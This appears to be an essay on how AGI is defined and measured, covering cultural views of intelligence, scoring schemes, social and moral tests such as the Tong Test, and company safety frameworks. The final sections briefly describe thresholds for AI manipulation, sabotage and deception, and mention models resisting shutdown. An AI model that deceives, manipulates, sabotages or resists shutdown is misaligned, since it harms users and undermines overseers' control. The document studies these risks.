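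The bias probably puts some people at a disadvantage but helps AI systems. A teacher in Lusaka who has never heard "White Christmas" loses a mark for something that has no bearing on her intelligence. An AI trained on much of the English-language internet may get full marks even if it can't recall a single Bemba proverb. Testing the AI on what educated Zambians know would show whether it matches a well-educated adult in Zambia, and it could well score lower.

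### What changes if the weights change

On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 per cent dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to the best systems now. It can still be used to work out how much the choice of domains matters.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| The original ten domains | 57 / 100 | 57% |
| Speed left out | 54 / 90 | 60% |
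| A social domain added, with 0 points out of 10 | 57 / 110 | 52% |
| A social domain added, with 10 points out of 10 | 67 / 110 | 61% |
| A social domain with half the total weight | 0.5 × 57 + 0.5 × (0 to 100) | 28.5% to 78.5% |

Adding social competence as an eleventh domain of equal weight would barely change GPT-5's total of 57, whatever its social score. The total would move by one-eleventh of the gap between the social score and 57, so it could fall by at most about five points or rise by at most about four. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, so the broad picture of progress would stay the same.

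Leaving out the social domain changes what 100 per cent means far more than it changes GPT-5's score. A system with full marks in all ten domains scores 100 per cent and is AGI by definition. If it then scored nothing in a new social domain, it would have 100 points out of 110, or 91 per cent, and would not be AGI. People who read that a machine has reached 100 per cent on a scale of human intelligence may reasonably assume that it can settle a quarrel as well as an educated adult, even though nobody had tested this.

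The last row of the table shows that the effect is small only because a social domain would be one of eleven. If social abilities made up half of intelligence, as the two halves of *nzelu* might suggest, they could lower the score by up to 28.5 points or raise it by up to 21.5. Even then, the score would not reflect Chewa parents' view that you cannot have cleverness without responsibility, because any weighted average lets a system make up for having none of one by having plenty of the other.

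### When one weakness limits the whole

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averages for this reason, although the examples concern memory and reasoning and not responsibility. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, and p sets how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The result approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores) as p approaches 0, and it equals the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

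Suppose a system scores 100 in each of the ten original domains and 10 in an added social domain. Its ordinary average is 92, its geometric mean is 81 and its harmonic mean is 55. The social domain has the same weight in all three calculations, so how an evaluator combines the scores can affect the overall score more than whether social ability is included.

Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent (Fourati's figure, one point above the original) to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. Most of GPT-5's drop is due to its score of zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the general point, and compare a system that scores 90 per cent overall but cannot store memories to a person with amnesia.

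Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another and that the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. This is persuasive for memory, since a system that forgets everything cannot do a job that lasts weeks, but much less persuasive for all ten domains. A deaf mathematician would score very low on auditory processing, so she would be rated barely intelligent under a rule that strictly scored a mind by its weakest ability. Anyone using such a rule first has to decide which abilities a mind cannot do without, and Chewa parents and psychometricians would give different answers.

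Fourati also points out that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on a later version of Chollet's grid puzzles, where one version of the model scored about 18 per cent. This is weak support, because the two tests' percentages have no common unit.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework includes social ability among its ten cognitive faculties. Burnell and colleagues had criticised earlier tests of AGI, including the one by Hendrycks's team, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking good comparisons with people. They draw on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments as well as correlations between test scores. Eight of the faculties are building blocks, such as perception, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

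Social cognition has three parts: social perception (reading faces, tones of voice and body language), theory of mind, and social skills, which include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. Burnell and colleagues note that deception and persuasion could be harmful in some contexts, but still count them as abilities. A system that became a better liar could therefore get a higher score for social cognition. That makes sense for a measure of social competence, but Dagomba and Tonga parents mean something very different by a smart child.

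Several of the other faculties are closer to popular ideas of intelligence than any of the broad abilities in CHC theory. Executive functions include inhibitory control, which means holding back a habitual response. Adults in six countries grouped self-restraint with reasoning. Metacognition includes knowing one's limits and noticing one's errors. Memory includes remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk when one gets to the shop.

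That example is almost the same as a Chewa errand. A child sent for water has to understand the request, remember it, plan a route and resist stopping to play, and the framework covers all of these abilities. Whether the child would go if nobody was checking is a matter of propensity. Burnell and colleagues set propensities aside, including a system's willingness to take risks and its fit with human values, though they call them critical for deciding how to use a system. Separating abilities from propensities is useful because otherwise a system that won't do something would get the same low mark as one that can't.

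Speed is also outside the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind want evaluators to measure it across all tasks and report it separately, but they note that a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection. They do count social cognition as a faculty. Hendrycks's team made nearly the opposite choices, treating speed as a domain and spreading social skills across other domains. Both teams say their frameworks are based on the science of the human mind, so that science evidently allows more than one way to divide up intelligence.

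### Profiles instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues propose to score a system on each of the ten faculties separately, by the percentage of a human sample it outperforms, rather than add the scores together. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, one above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone.

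Fewer than half of people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) would do so. The real share would be larger because human abilities tend to be correlated. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still be more capable overall than most people.

With a profile, no one has to decide how much social cognition should count relative to, say, perception. But someone still has to decide how much each test counts within a faculty, because each faculty's result combines several tests. If a system outperformed 90 per cent of people at deception and 10 per cent at cooperation, averaging the two would put it at the median for social skills. Readers would need the separate results to see that it was much better at deception than at cooperation.

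Most of the social tests did not exist when the framework appeared, and social cognition cannot count toward a score until good tests exist. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, to design tests for social cognition and the four other abilities with the largest gaps in testing. The competition offered $200,000 in prizes, with results due on 1 June.

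### The people in the comparison

The human sample leaves out adults without an upper secondary education, and Burnell and colleagues don't specify which countries or languages it should cover. On many tests, the schooling requirement would make the human median harder for AI to reach, even though it excludes people whose strengths lie outside school. Suppose that 40 of every 100 adults in a country left school early, that all 40 do worse on a certain memory test than anyone who stayed on, and that an AI scores exactly at the median of those who stayed. The AI outperforms half of the sample, but it would outperform 70 of the 100 adults (the 40 early leavers and half of the other 60). The gap could be large on tasks like repeating a list of words backwards, which most of the Kunene children without schooling could not do.

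On other tasks, the requirement may make no difference or lower the bar. Schooling gives no obvious advantage in negotiating the price of a goat, and people who do it for a living may be better at it than graduates. So the requirement could make a system look weaker at memory tests and stronger at social ones than it would if compared with all adults.

The framework has one good safeguard against unfair tests. Burnell and colleagues ask for several kinds of task for each faculty, with different structures and formats, because a quirk of format can raise or lower the scores of both people and machines. If the human sample came from several countries, researchers would also have to check that scores were comparable across countries, which psychologists have found difficult even within Europe.

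### Doing it every time

Most ability tests measure whether a test-taker can do something, but an errand also requires that they do it every time. Google DeepMind has since launched a benchmark that comes closer to measuring this consistency. It uses 544 prompts to check whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model that answers a question correctly 95 per cent of the time has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting it right ten times in a row (0.95 to the power of 10), if each attempt is independent.

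Reliability here means performing consistently, as a reliable car does. Chewa parents want that too, since a forgetful child can't be relied on for errands, but by reliability they also mean that a child can be trusted. A model could be reliable in the first sense, answering every simple question correctly, and still mislead its user when it had something to gain.

Predicting how a system will behave from a test score takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that good evidence for each step does not automatically support the whole chain, because the steps may use the same name for different things. Companies selling AI tools for legal research advertised them as free of invented material, based on how the tools were built. A later evaluation found such material in more than 17 per cent of answers. The same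 mistake is easy to make with "social cognition". A model may do well on stories about mouldy crisps, and a product built on it may please customers, but neither result shows that the product would treat a confused pensioner fairly.

### A general factor in AI scores

People who do well on one ability test tend to do well on others. If the same were true of machines, leaving out a social test might matter little, because the other scores would predict the result. Several researchers have looked for this pattern by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

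Studies of AI models' benchmark scores usually find a strong general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, against 40 to 60 per cent in typical human studies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found about 66 per cent for 591 models on twelve.

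These figures do not mean that machines have more general intelligence than people. If children aged 5 to 15 took the same tests, the older ones would do better at nearly everything, so the scores would correlate strongly even if reading and arithmetic were unrelated among children of the same age. Newer AI models likewise tend to be better than older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. That is still high, but models also learn from overlapping text, and companies train them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Ilić and Gignac concluded that "achievement" was a better word than "intelligence" for what their factor measured.

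The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64 per cent. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. The number of factors also depends on the tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors overlapped, but the largest accounted for only a third of the variation the benchmarks shared.

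None of Krakauer's five benchmarks tests how a model deals with people. A factor drawn from mathematics, programming and science can rank models well on those subjects without predicting their social ability, just as a factor drawn from puzzles and vocabulary can rank Kenyan schoolchildren without predicting who knows which herb treats a stomach ache. To find out whether social ability rises with the rest, researchers would have to give many models of about the same age a good test of cooperation or negotiation along with the usual benchmarks, and measure how strongly the scores correlate.

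## Which definitions of machine intelligence include social or moral competence?

Google DeepMind's framework counts social cognition as an ability but leaves out how a system tends to behave. Other researchers want to define machine intelligence to include good conduct or good judgement. One of their proposals has a simulator and published scores, while others have no test.

### The Tong Test

Researchers at Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) have gone furthest towards making values part of a test for AGI. In *The Tong Test* ("tong" is Chinese for "general"), Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that an AGI must cope with an unlimited range of situations. A household robot might come across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill beside some spilt coffee, or a small child who asks for sharp scissors. Nobody can write instructions for every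 such case, so the robot has to work out for itself what needs doing. Peng and colleagues think values would drive it to do so, and therefore treat them as part of general intelligence.

The test takes place in a simulated world that includes other people, and it scores six dimensions on five levels each. Five of the dimensions are abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. The sixth is value, whose levels run from physiological and survival needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group. A system's level in each dimension is the level of the hardest task it can complete, so the result is six numbers. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 in vision and value, and level 3 in motor skills and reasoning.

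Assessors test a system's values by putting it in a scene without giving it a goal. In one example, a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table. If the system moves the cup to a safer place, the assessors take this as a sign that it values safety.

A single act like this is hard to interpret. The system might have moved the cup because it prefers tidy tables, or because its developer trained it on scenes with cups. If it leaves the cup alone, it may not have detected the danger or may be bad at gripping cups, so the value score may partly measure vision or dexterity. Peng and colleagues would generate new scenes for every test, which makes memorised answers less likely but does not rule out the other explanations.

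Ranking the levels with group values at the top is also a moral judgement. Peng and colleagues base their scheme on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, Clayton Alderfer's theory of existence, relatedness and growth, and Shalom Schwartz's research on values. All three psychologists worked in the United States or Israel. The Tong Test comes from Beijing, but it is based on academic theories rather than research into what Chinese people mean by intelligence.

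### From the plan to working tests

BIGAI launched its testing platform in April 2025. BIGAI's *Latest Updates* also reports a Beijing city standard for testing the visual abilities of general AI in homes, which took effect on 1 September 2026. The tests run in a simulator that Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *TongSIM*. The simulator has 115 indoor scenes and a virtual city. In one task in the city, a robot must move through a moving crowd while keeping a polite distance from people.

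In *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 333 parents of children aged three to six on a Chinese online platform to match tasks to children's ages. The parents rated how well their child could do each of 124 things. One was whether the child would warn them if they were carrying a pile of books towards a puddle they couldn't see. A factor analysis produced three factors: cognitive reasoning, motor control and social interaction. The social factor included comforting people and *yanli you huo* (noticing jobs that need doing).

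Chewa and Dagomba parents would recognise that last quality. But the survey questions covered what children could do, not which of these things made them intelligent, so the answers do not show the parents' implicit theory of intelligence.

The test for machines then left out most of the social behaviour. Peng, He and colleagues gave four AI models eight tasks: packing a suitcase, working out what buttons do, tidying a desk, choosing a gift, counting objects, building with blocks, doing a jigsaw and cleaning a room. Only choosing a gift clearly requires thinking about another person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar set in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*. They classified setting tables, tidying rooms and packing as "social activity", although a robot could do all three with nobody else present, and put choosing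 gifts under "object understanding". The best of their 17 models averaged 24.53 out of 100, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems now.

The value dimension is the most original part of the Tong Test, and BIGAI has published the least about it. BIGAI's *General Testing* describes a value test based on an in-house dataset but shows rankings only for tasks. *Specialized Testing* describes another that uses psychological questionnaires. These record how a system describes its values, whereas the example of the cup on the table was meant to show how a system's behaviour could reveal them.

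### Separating ability from conduct

Another BIGAI team partly solved the problem of interpreting the cup. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 550 scenes in which a system can reach an ordinary goal either by following a social norm or by breaking it. For instance, a robot that has to get across a road can use the crossing or ignore it. The researchers run each scene first without mentioning the norm, then with a hint about the kind of norm involved, and then with the rule spelled out. A system that complies only when told the rule evidently had the ability to comply all along.

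Three AI models followed the norm in 24.7 per cent of trials without a hint, 43.9 per cent with a broad hint and 63.8 per cent with the exact rule. They never washed a used dish without a hint, but did so in 42.7 per cent of trials with the exact rule.

The lapses may not reflect indifference to the norms. When Zhao and colleagues described the relevant objects in the scene to one model, Gemini 3 Pro, without mentioning a norm, compliance rose from 21.6 to 67.1 per cent, nearly as high as when they stated the rule (70.4 per cent). More than half of this model's lapses were therefore probably failures to notice something important or see why it mattered, since describing the objects would not improve the behaviour of a model that was indifferent to the norm.

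### Wise machines

A second proposal would make wisdom the goal. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI has become cleverer without becoming correspondingly wiser, mainly because it is weak at metacognition. They see wisdom as a way of handling problems that analysis alone cannot solve, such as choosing between two goods that have no common measure. People use rules of thumb for such problems, and metacognition helps them choose the right rule and notice when it fails. Metacognition includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to context.

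An assessor could test this by asking a system for advice about two sisters who disagree over who should care for their mother. The assessor would mark how the system reasoned, for example whether it asked for the other sister's side or noticed that it knew nothing about the mother's wishes. Two trained assessors would probably agree on those marks more often than on which sister should give up her job, so this approach requires less agreement about morality than a list of correct answers would.

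Treating wisdom as metacognition still involves some moral choices, because someone who believes that a daughter's duty is clear may regard weighing different perspectives on it as evasion. Metacognition is also an ability that a con artist can use as well as anyone. Johnson and colleagues expect wiser machines to be more cooperative and safer, which is plausible but would have to be checked against how such machines behave.

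The proposal rests mainly on psychological research into wisdom. Igor Grossmann, who co-wrote it, also worked on the twelve-country survey of who seems wise. Participants in that survey associated wisdom with considering others' perspectives and admitting that one might be wrong, but less strongly than with reflection. The survey therefore gives clearer support for counting these habits as part of wisdom than for treating them as central to it.

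### Intelligence as performance in a context

Blair Attard-Frost doubts that anyone can measure intelligence apart from its setting. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Attard-Frost describes intelligence as "value-laden cognitive performance" that the agent, its environment and the people measuring it all help produce. Attard-Frost compares the usual tests to studying cells in a glass dish, and prefers to study cognition where it normally happens.

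Suppose a hospital introduces an AI system that plans nurses' shifts. A conventional test would count its errors on a thousand invented rotas. An assessor who followed Attard-Frost would go to the ward and judge how well the nurses, managers and AI system worked together. A manager worried about costs and a nurse worried about sleep might judge the same month differently. Attard-Frost could reply that the conventional test only hides this disagreement, because whoever defined an "error" has already favoured one view over the other.

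That is a fair reply, but it does not help a hospital choose between two systems that other hospitals have tried in different conditions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that Attard-Frost's account may be hard to apply and to use for comparisons. The account draws on academic work about science and society and on Attard-Frost's values, since "queering intelligence" is an explicit aim.

### Groups that think together

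Some accounts assess a group instead of an individual, most simply by giving the group a problem and scoring the result. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, five rescuers search a flooded area for supplies, and it takes two of them to collect an item. Rescuers trained with information about the whole scene averaged 19.24 points each, against 14.75 for those that learned separately. Assessors can easily agree on such a score, but it is the team's total divided by five, so it would not show whether one rescuer did most of the work.

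The American philosopher John Dewey had a more demanding idea of group intelligence. He saw democracy as a way of using "social intelligence" to solve shared problems, by bringing conflicts into the open where people could discuss and judge them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also draw on, adds that a democracy has to include everyone, allow dissent and revise its decisions in light of their consequences.

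Anderson's example is Bina Agarwal's study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women were busy at home. Leaving women out made these groups less fair and less efficient. An assessor could check whether any group, including one with AI members, hears from the people who know the problem best and corrects its mistakes. That would measure the group's conduct as well as its ability. This view comes from pragmatism, a philosophical tradition, and it would be wrong to attribute it to Americans in general.

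### Ubuntu and Indigenous accounts

Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) starts from Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. Mhlambi argues that AI research inherited a Western picture of the person as a rational individual, and that this picture makes harm to relationships easy to overlook. The paper proposes a framework for governing AI but no test of intelligence. An assessor who applied its ideas would ask how a system affects relations between people. A lending program might predict each applicant's repayments accurately and still do badly if it cut a whole neighbourhood off from credit.

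This account rests on a philosophical tradition, whereas Serpell's account of *nzelu* rests on interviews, and the two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions. In the twelve-country survey, the South African participants, who spoke Zulu or Sepedi, tended to rate the more socially aware of two equally reflective people as slightly less wise. This doesn't refute Ubuntu, because the survey didn't cover what makes someone a person. But it is a good reason not to assume that Mhlambi, or any other philosopher, describes what Zulu speakers mean by wisdom or intelligence.

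Jason Edward Lewis, Hēmi Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez (2024) argue in *Abundant intelligences* that mainstream AI depends on a narrow, Western idea of intelligence. They describe an Indigenous-led research programme that aims to design AI from Indigenous knowledge systems instead. The programme works through several research groups with ties to particular communities, so it starts from what those communities know rather than from an outsider's survey of their beliefs.

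"Indigenous" covers many peoples, so a programme like this has no reason to produce a single definition or score. A system that one community considered respectful could be useless or offensive in another. Having no single standard is a strength if the aim is to build something a community wants, but it is little help in deciding whether a system has reached AGI.

### Can assessors agree, and on whose morality?

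The proposals differ most in how far two assessors could agree on a result.

| Proposal | Ability or conduct? | Could two assessors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Tong Test | Both, with a separate score for values | Probably on tasks, less clearly on values |
| Wise machines | Mainly ability | Probably, with training |
| Attard-Frost's account | Conduct in a particular setting | Only if they want the same things |
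| Democratic social intelligence | Both, for a whole group | More easily on results than on fairness |
| Ubuntu | Conduct towards others | No scoring method |
| Abundant Intelligences | Each community decides | Perhaps within a community |

Even for the Tong Test, the evidence is incomplete. Peng, He and colleagues marked the models' attempts by hand and acknowledge that they did not examine in depth how reliable their marking was. They compared these marks with parents' opinions of their six-year-olds, a different kind of evidence. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Goertzel calls standard tests useful tools for AGI systems under development, but warns against treating them as definitive measurements because general intelligence, unlike temperature, has no precise definition.

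In *NormAct*, a human and an automatic scorer agreed on 238 of 240 answers. Zhao and colleagues had already decided which norm applied in each scene, so the agreement shows only that the scorers could recognise a breach of that norm. Families differ about whether to wash a cup straight after using it, for example, and two scorers can agree perfectly while applying a rule that many families reject. The researchers say that their norms are not culturally universal.

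One response is to let users decide how much each moral value counts. *Value Compass Leaderboard* (2025) scores language models on several basic values and combines the scores with weights that can differ between individuals and cultures. A model that scores 80 for respecting tradition and 40 for independent thinking would get 70 overall from someone who gives tradition three-quarters of the weight, and 50 from someone who gives independent thinking three-quarters. This is an improvement because it makes the moral choice visible, but using a single set of weights for a whole culture hides the disagreement within it.

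### Choosing a definition together

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would let the people AI affects help decide how to define intelligence. They draw on the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian, who argue that when research on a thick concept (one that both describes and evaluates) affects communities, its values should come from a political process that includes everyone with a stake. Warne and Burningham prefer a statistical definition of intelligence because cultural definitions vary. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that this variation reflects real disagreements about values, which statistics cannot settle.

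They think publishing the values behind a definition would not be enough. They cite Ahmad Elabbar's research on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 89 per cent of government reviews of the summary for policymakers came from developed nations. Elabbar argues that transparency does little for people who lack the expertise to see what difference a technical choice makes. For example, a parent in Lusaka could read that an AGI test gives ten points to speed but be unable to tell what would change if those points went to trustworthiness.

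The alternatives they suggest include elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, where small groups of selected members of the public debate an issue. They don't want a referendum on every question, and they accept that specialists are indispensable. An assembly could decide whether a system must be trustworthy to count as intelligent, or whether brilliance can make up for dishonesty. Psychologists would then design the tasks and check that assessors agreed on the scores.

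This method reflects particular values, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who thinks elders should decide such matters has no reason to accept an assembly's verdict. No assembly represents the whole world, and one in Ireland could not settle what a test should measure in Zambia. Different assemblies might choose different definitions, which would suit researchers who want AI to have many goals, but not a government that needs one threshold.

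The result would also depend on who could attend. An assembly that met while women were busy at home would repeat the forestry groups' mistake.

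## What do company safety thresholds and AI laws measure?

Companies and lawmakers have set safety thresholds without an agreed definition of AGI. Most depend on a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or on the amount of computing power used to train a model. A program that could only design viruses might cross one without being generally intelligent by anyone's definition. The main exception was a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which valuable rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

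### What the companies look for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. The table shows the main triggers, using the lower level (High) for OpenAI.

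| Company | What triggers the threshold | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons | Novices with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI | Automating cyberattacks on fairly well-defended targets | None named |
| OpenAI | Speeding up AI research | Its researchers in 2024, if each had a capable engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind | Helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | What attackers could do without the model |
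| Google DeepMind | Manipulating people in high-stakes situations | None named |
| Google DeepMind | Speeding up or automating AI research | Google's own research teams |
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | People with, for example, a science degree |
| Anthropic | Replacing the scarce experts needed to invent new ones | A few hundred world-leading specialists |
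| Anthropic | Being able to sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily | None named |
| Anthropic | Replacing its researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Its whole research staff, or earlier progress |

A model could excel at teaching, nursing and managing a household without crossing any of these thresholds. The thresholds do not depend on how many things a model can do, although in practice the models that companies worry about are general.

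Some of the comparisons are with a fixed date. Anthropic asks whether a team could now do something that, with the best AI models of 2023, would have needed a world-leading specialist. Suppose a novice had a 1 per cent chance of making a weapon with the models of 2023, and each year's new model added two percentage points. Each new model would look almost harmless compared with the previous year's, but the fifth would have raised the chance from 1 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent.

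### From test to safeguard at OpenAI

In OpenAI's framework, a model goes through several steps between a test and a safeguard. For cybersecurity, they work like this:

1. Staff run automated tests that are cheap enough to repeat on many versions of a model, such as asking it to break into a practice network.
2. If the results are worrying, experts examine the model in more depth.
3. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has reached High or Critical.
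4. If it has reached High, OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before releasing it. If it has reached Critical, OpenAI needs them during development as well.
5. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders take the final decision.

OpenAI went through much of this process in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability, based on tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments, but it did not say that Astra had definitely reached that level. The conclusion therefore depended both on what Astra could do and on how much doubt the experts would tolerate.

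The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a High model if the safeguards are good enough. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

### Persuasion leaves one framework and manipulation enters another

The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in late 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* explained that the company would instead handle it through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

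The new criteria also help to explain the change. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion fits the last criterion badly. If a million people gradually come to believe something false about a vaccine, the harm may be severe, but it builds up slowly and some of them may change their minds. Fortune reports that some experts praised the new framework's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns about the framework.

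Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new tests for this, some with human participants.

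The table of contents of version 3.1 lists five stages for managing a risk, from identifying it to deciding whether to accept it. For manipulation, staff might first identify a situation in which changing people's beliefs could do great harm, such as an election or a bank run. They would then assess how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, for example by comparing the decisions of people who have talked to it with those of people who have not. Finally, they would add safeguards, assess the remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

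The hardest part is judging from an experiment whether a model could cause "severe harm". An effect that might seem weak in an experiment, such as changing the decisions of 2 per cent of participants, would change two million decisions among 100 million users. The harm a model could do therefore depends on how many people use it and what they are deciding, neither of which is an ability of the model.

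OpenAI has since brought manipulation back as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, but not in the *Preparedness Framework*. In an accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that the new document explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements, including California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. The Code lists harmful manipulation as a risk, so legal requirements are the most likely reason OpenAI brought it back. The three companies disagreed about which document should deal with persuasion, but none seems to have changed its mind about whether persuasion is part of intelligence.

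These frameworks do cover social competence, but they treat it as a danger. Burnell and colleagues would give a model credit for being persuasive, while Google's safety staff would treat the same result as a warning. Neither group would learn from that result whether the model tends to use its skill honestly.

### When Anthropic's models speed up research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to measuring general ability, because research needs planning, judgement and knowledge. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is probably the cause.

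"Dramatically" means at least twice as fast. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, for a combined factor of 9. At twice the pace, two such years of progress fit into one, so the factor is 9 × 9, or 81, rather than 18. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily count, since twice as much work may not produce twice as much progress.

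Anthropic narrowed this threshold in July 2026 so that it requires the overall pace of progress to rise. If progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI's help, but AI kept it at 9, the threshold would not be met, despite AI's enormous contribution. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, but admits that this has been difficult to define.

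Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold is also difficult. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's later evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

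On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing for investors, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A document dated the day before says that Anthropic does not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, meets the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document is about a single model and the announcement is about the direction of the research. Testing a model could not have settled where the research is heading.

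For models beyond this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test the models for bad tendencies, and publish reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including protection against attempts by the most capable governments to steal a model, but says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. Its first policy, in 2023, linked safeguards to thresholds more tightly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under that policy the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

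A model reaches the threshold for sabotage when it is capable of some independent action and deception and people trust it with sensitive work. Whether it is inclined to deceive anyone matters only later, when the company has to argue that the model is safe. A weak model is safe because it could not carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. For a stronger one, Anthropic expects to need evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses both kinds of argument, claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from their known faults is low.

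A Chewa parent might find this sensible, since whether a child can be trusted with the water jar matters only once the child is strong enough to lift it.

### Generality in European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than the company frameworks to defining general intelligence. It regulates "general-purpose" models, which display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not list the tasks or name a human baseline. Its preamble suggests a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained in a certain way on a large amount of data.

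In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech produces language, but it does too narrow a range of tasks to count, even if its training took ten times that many operations.

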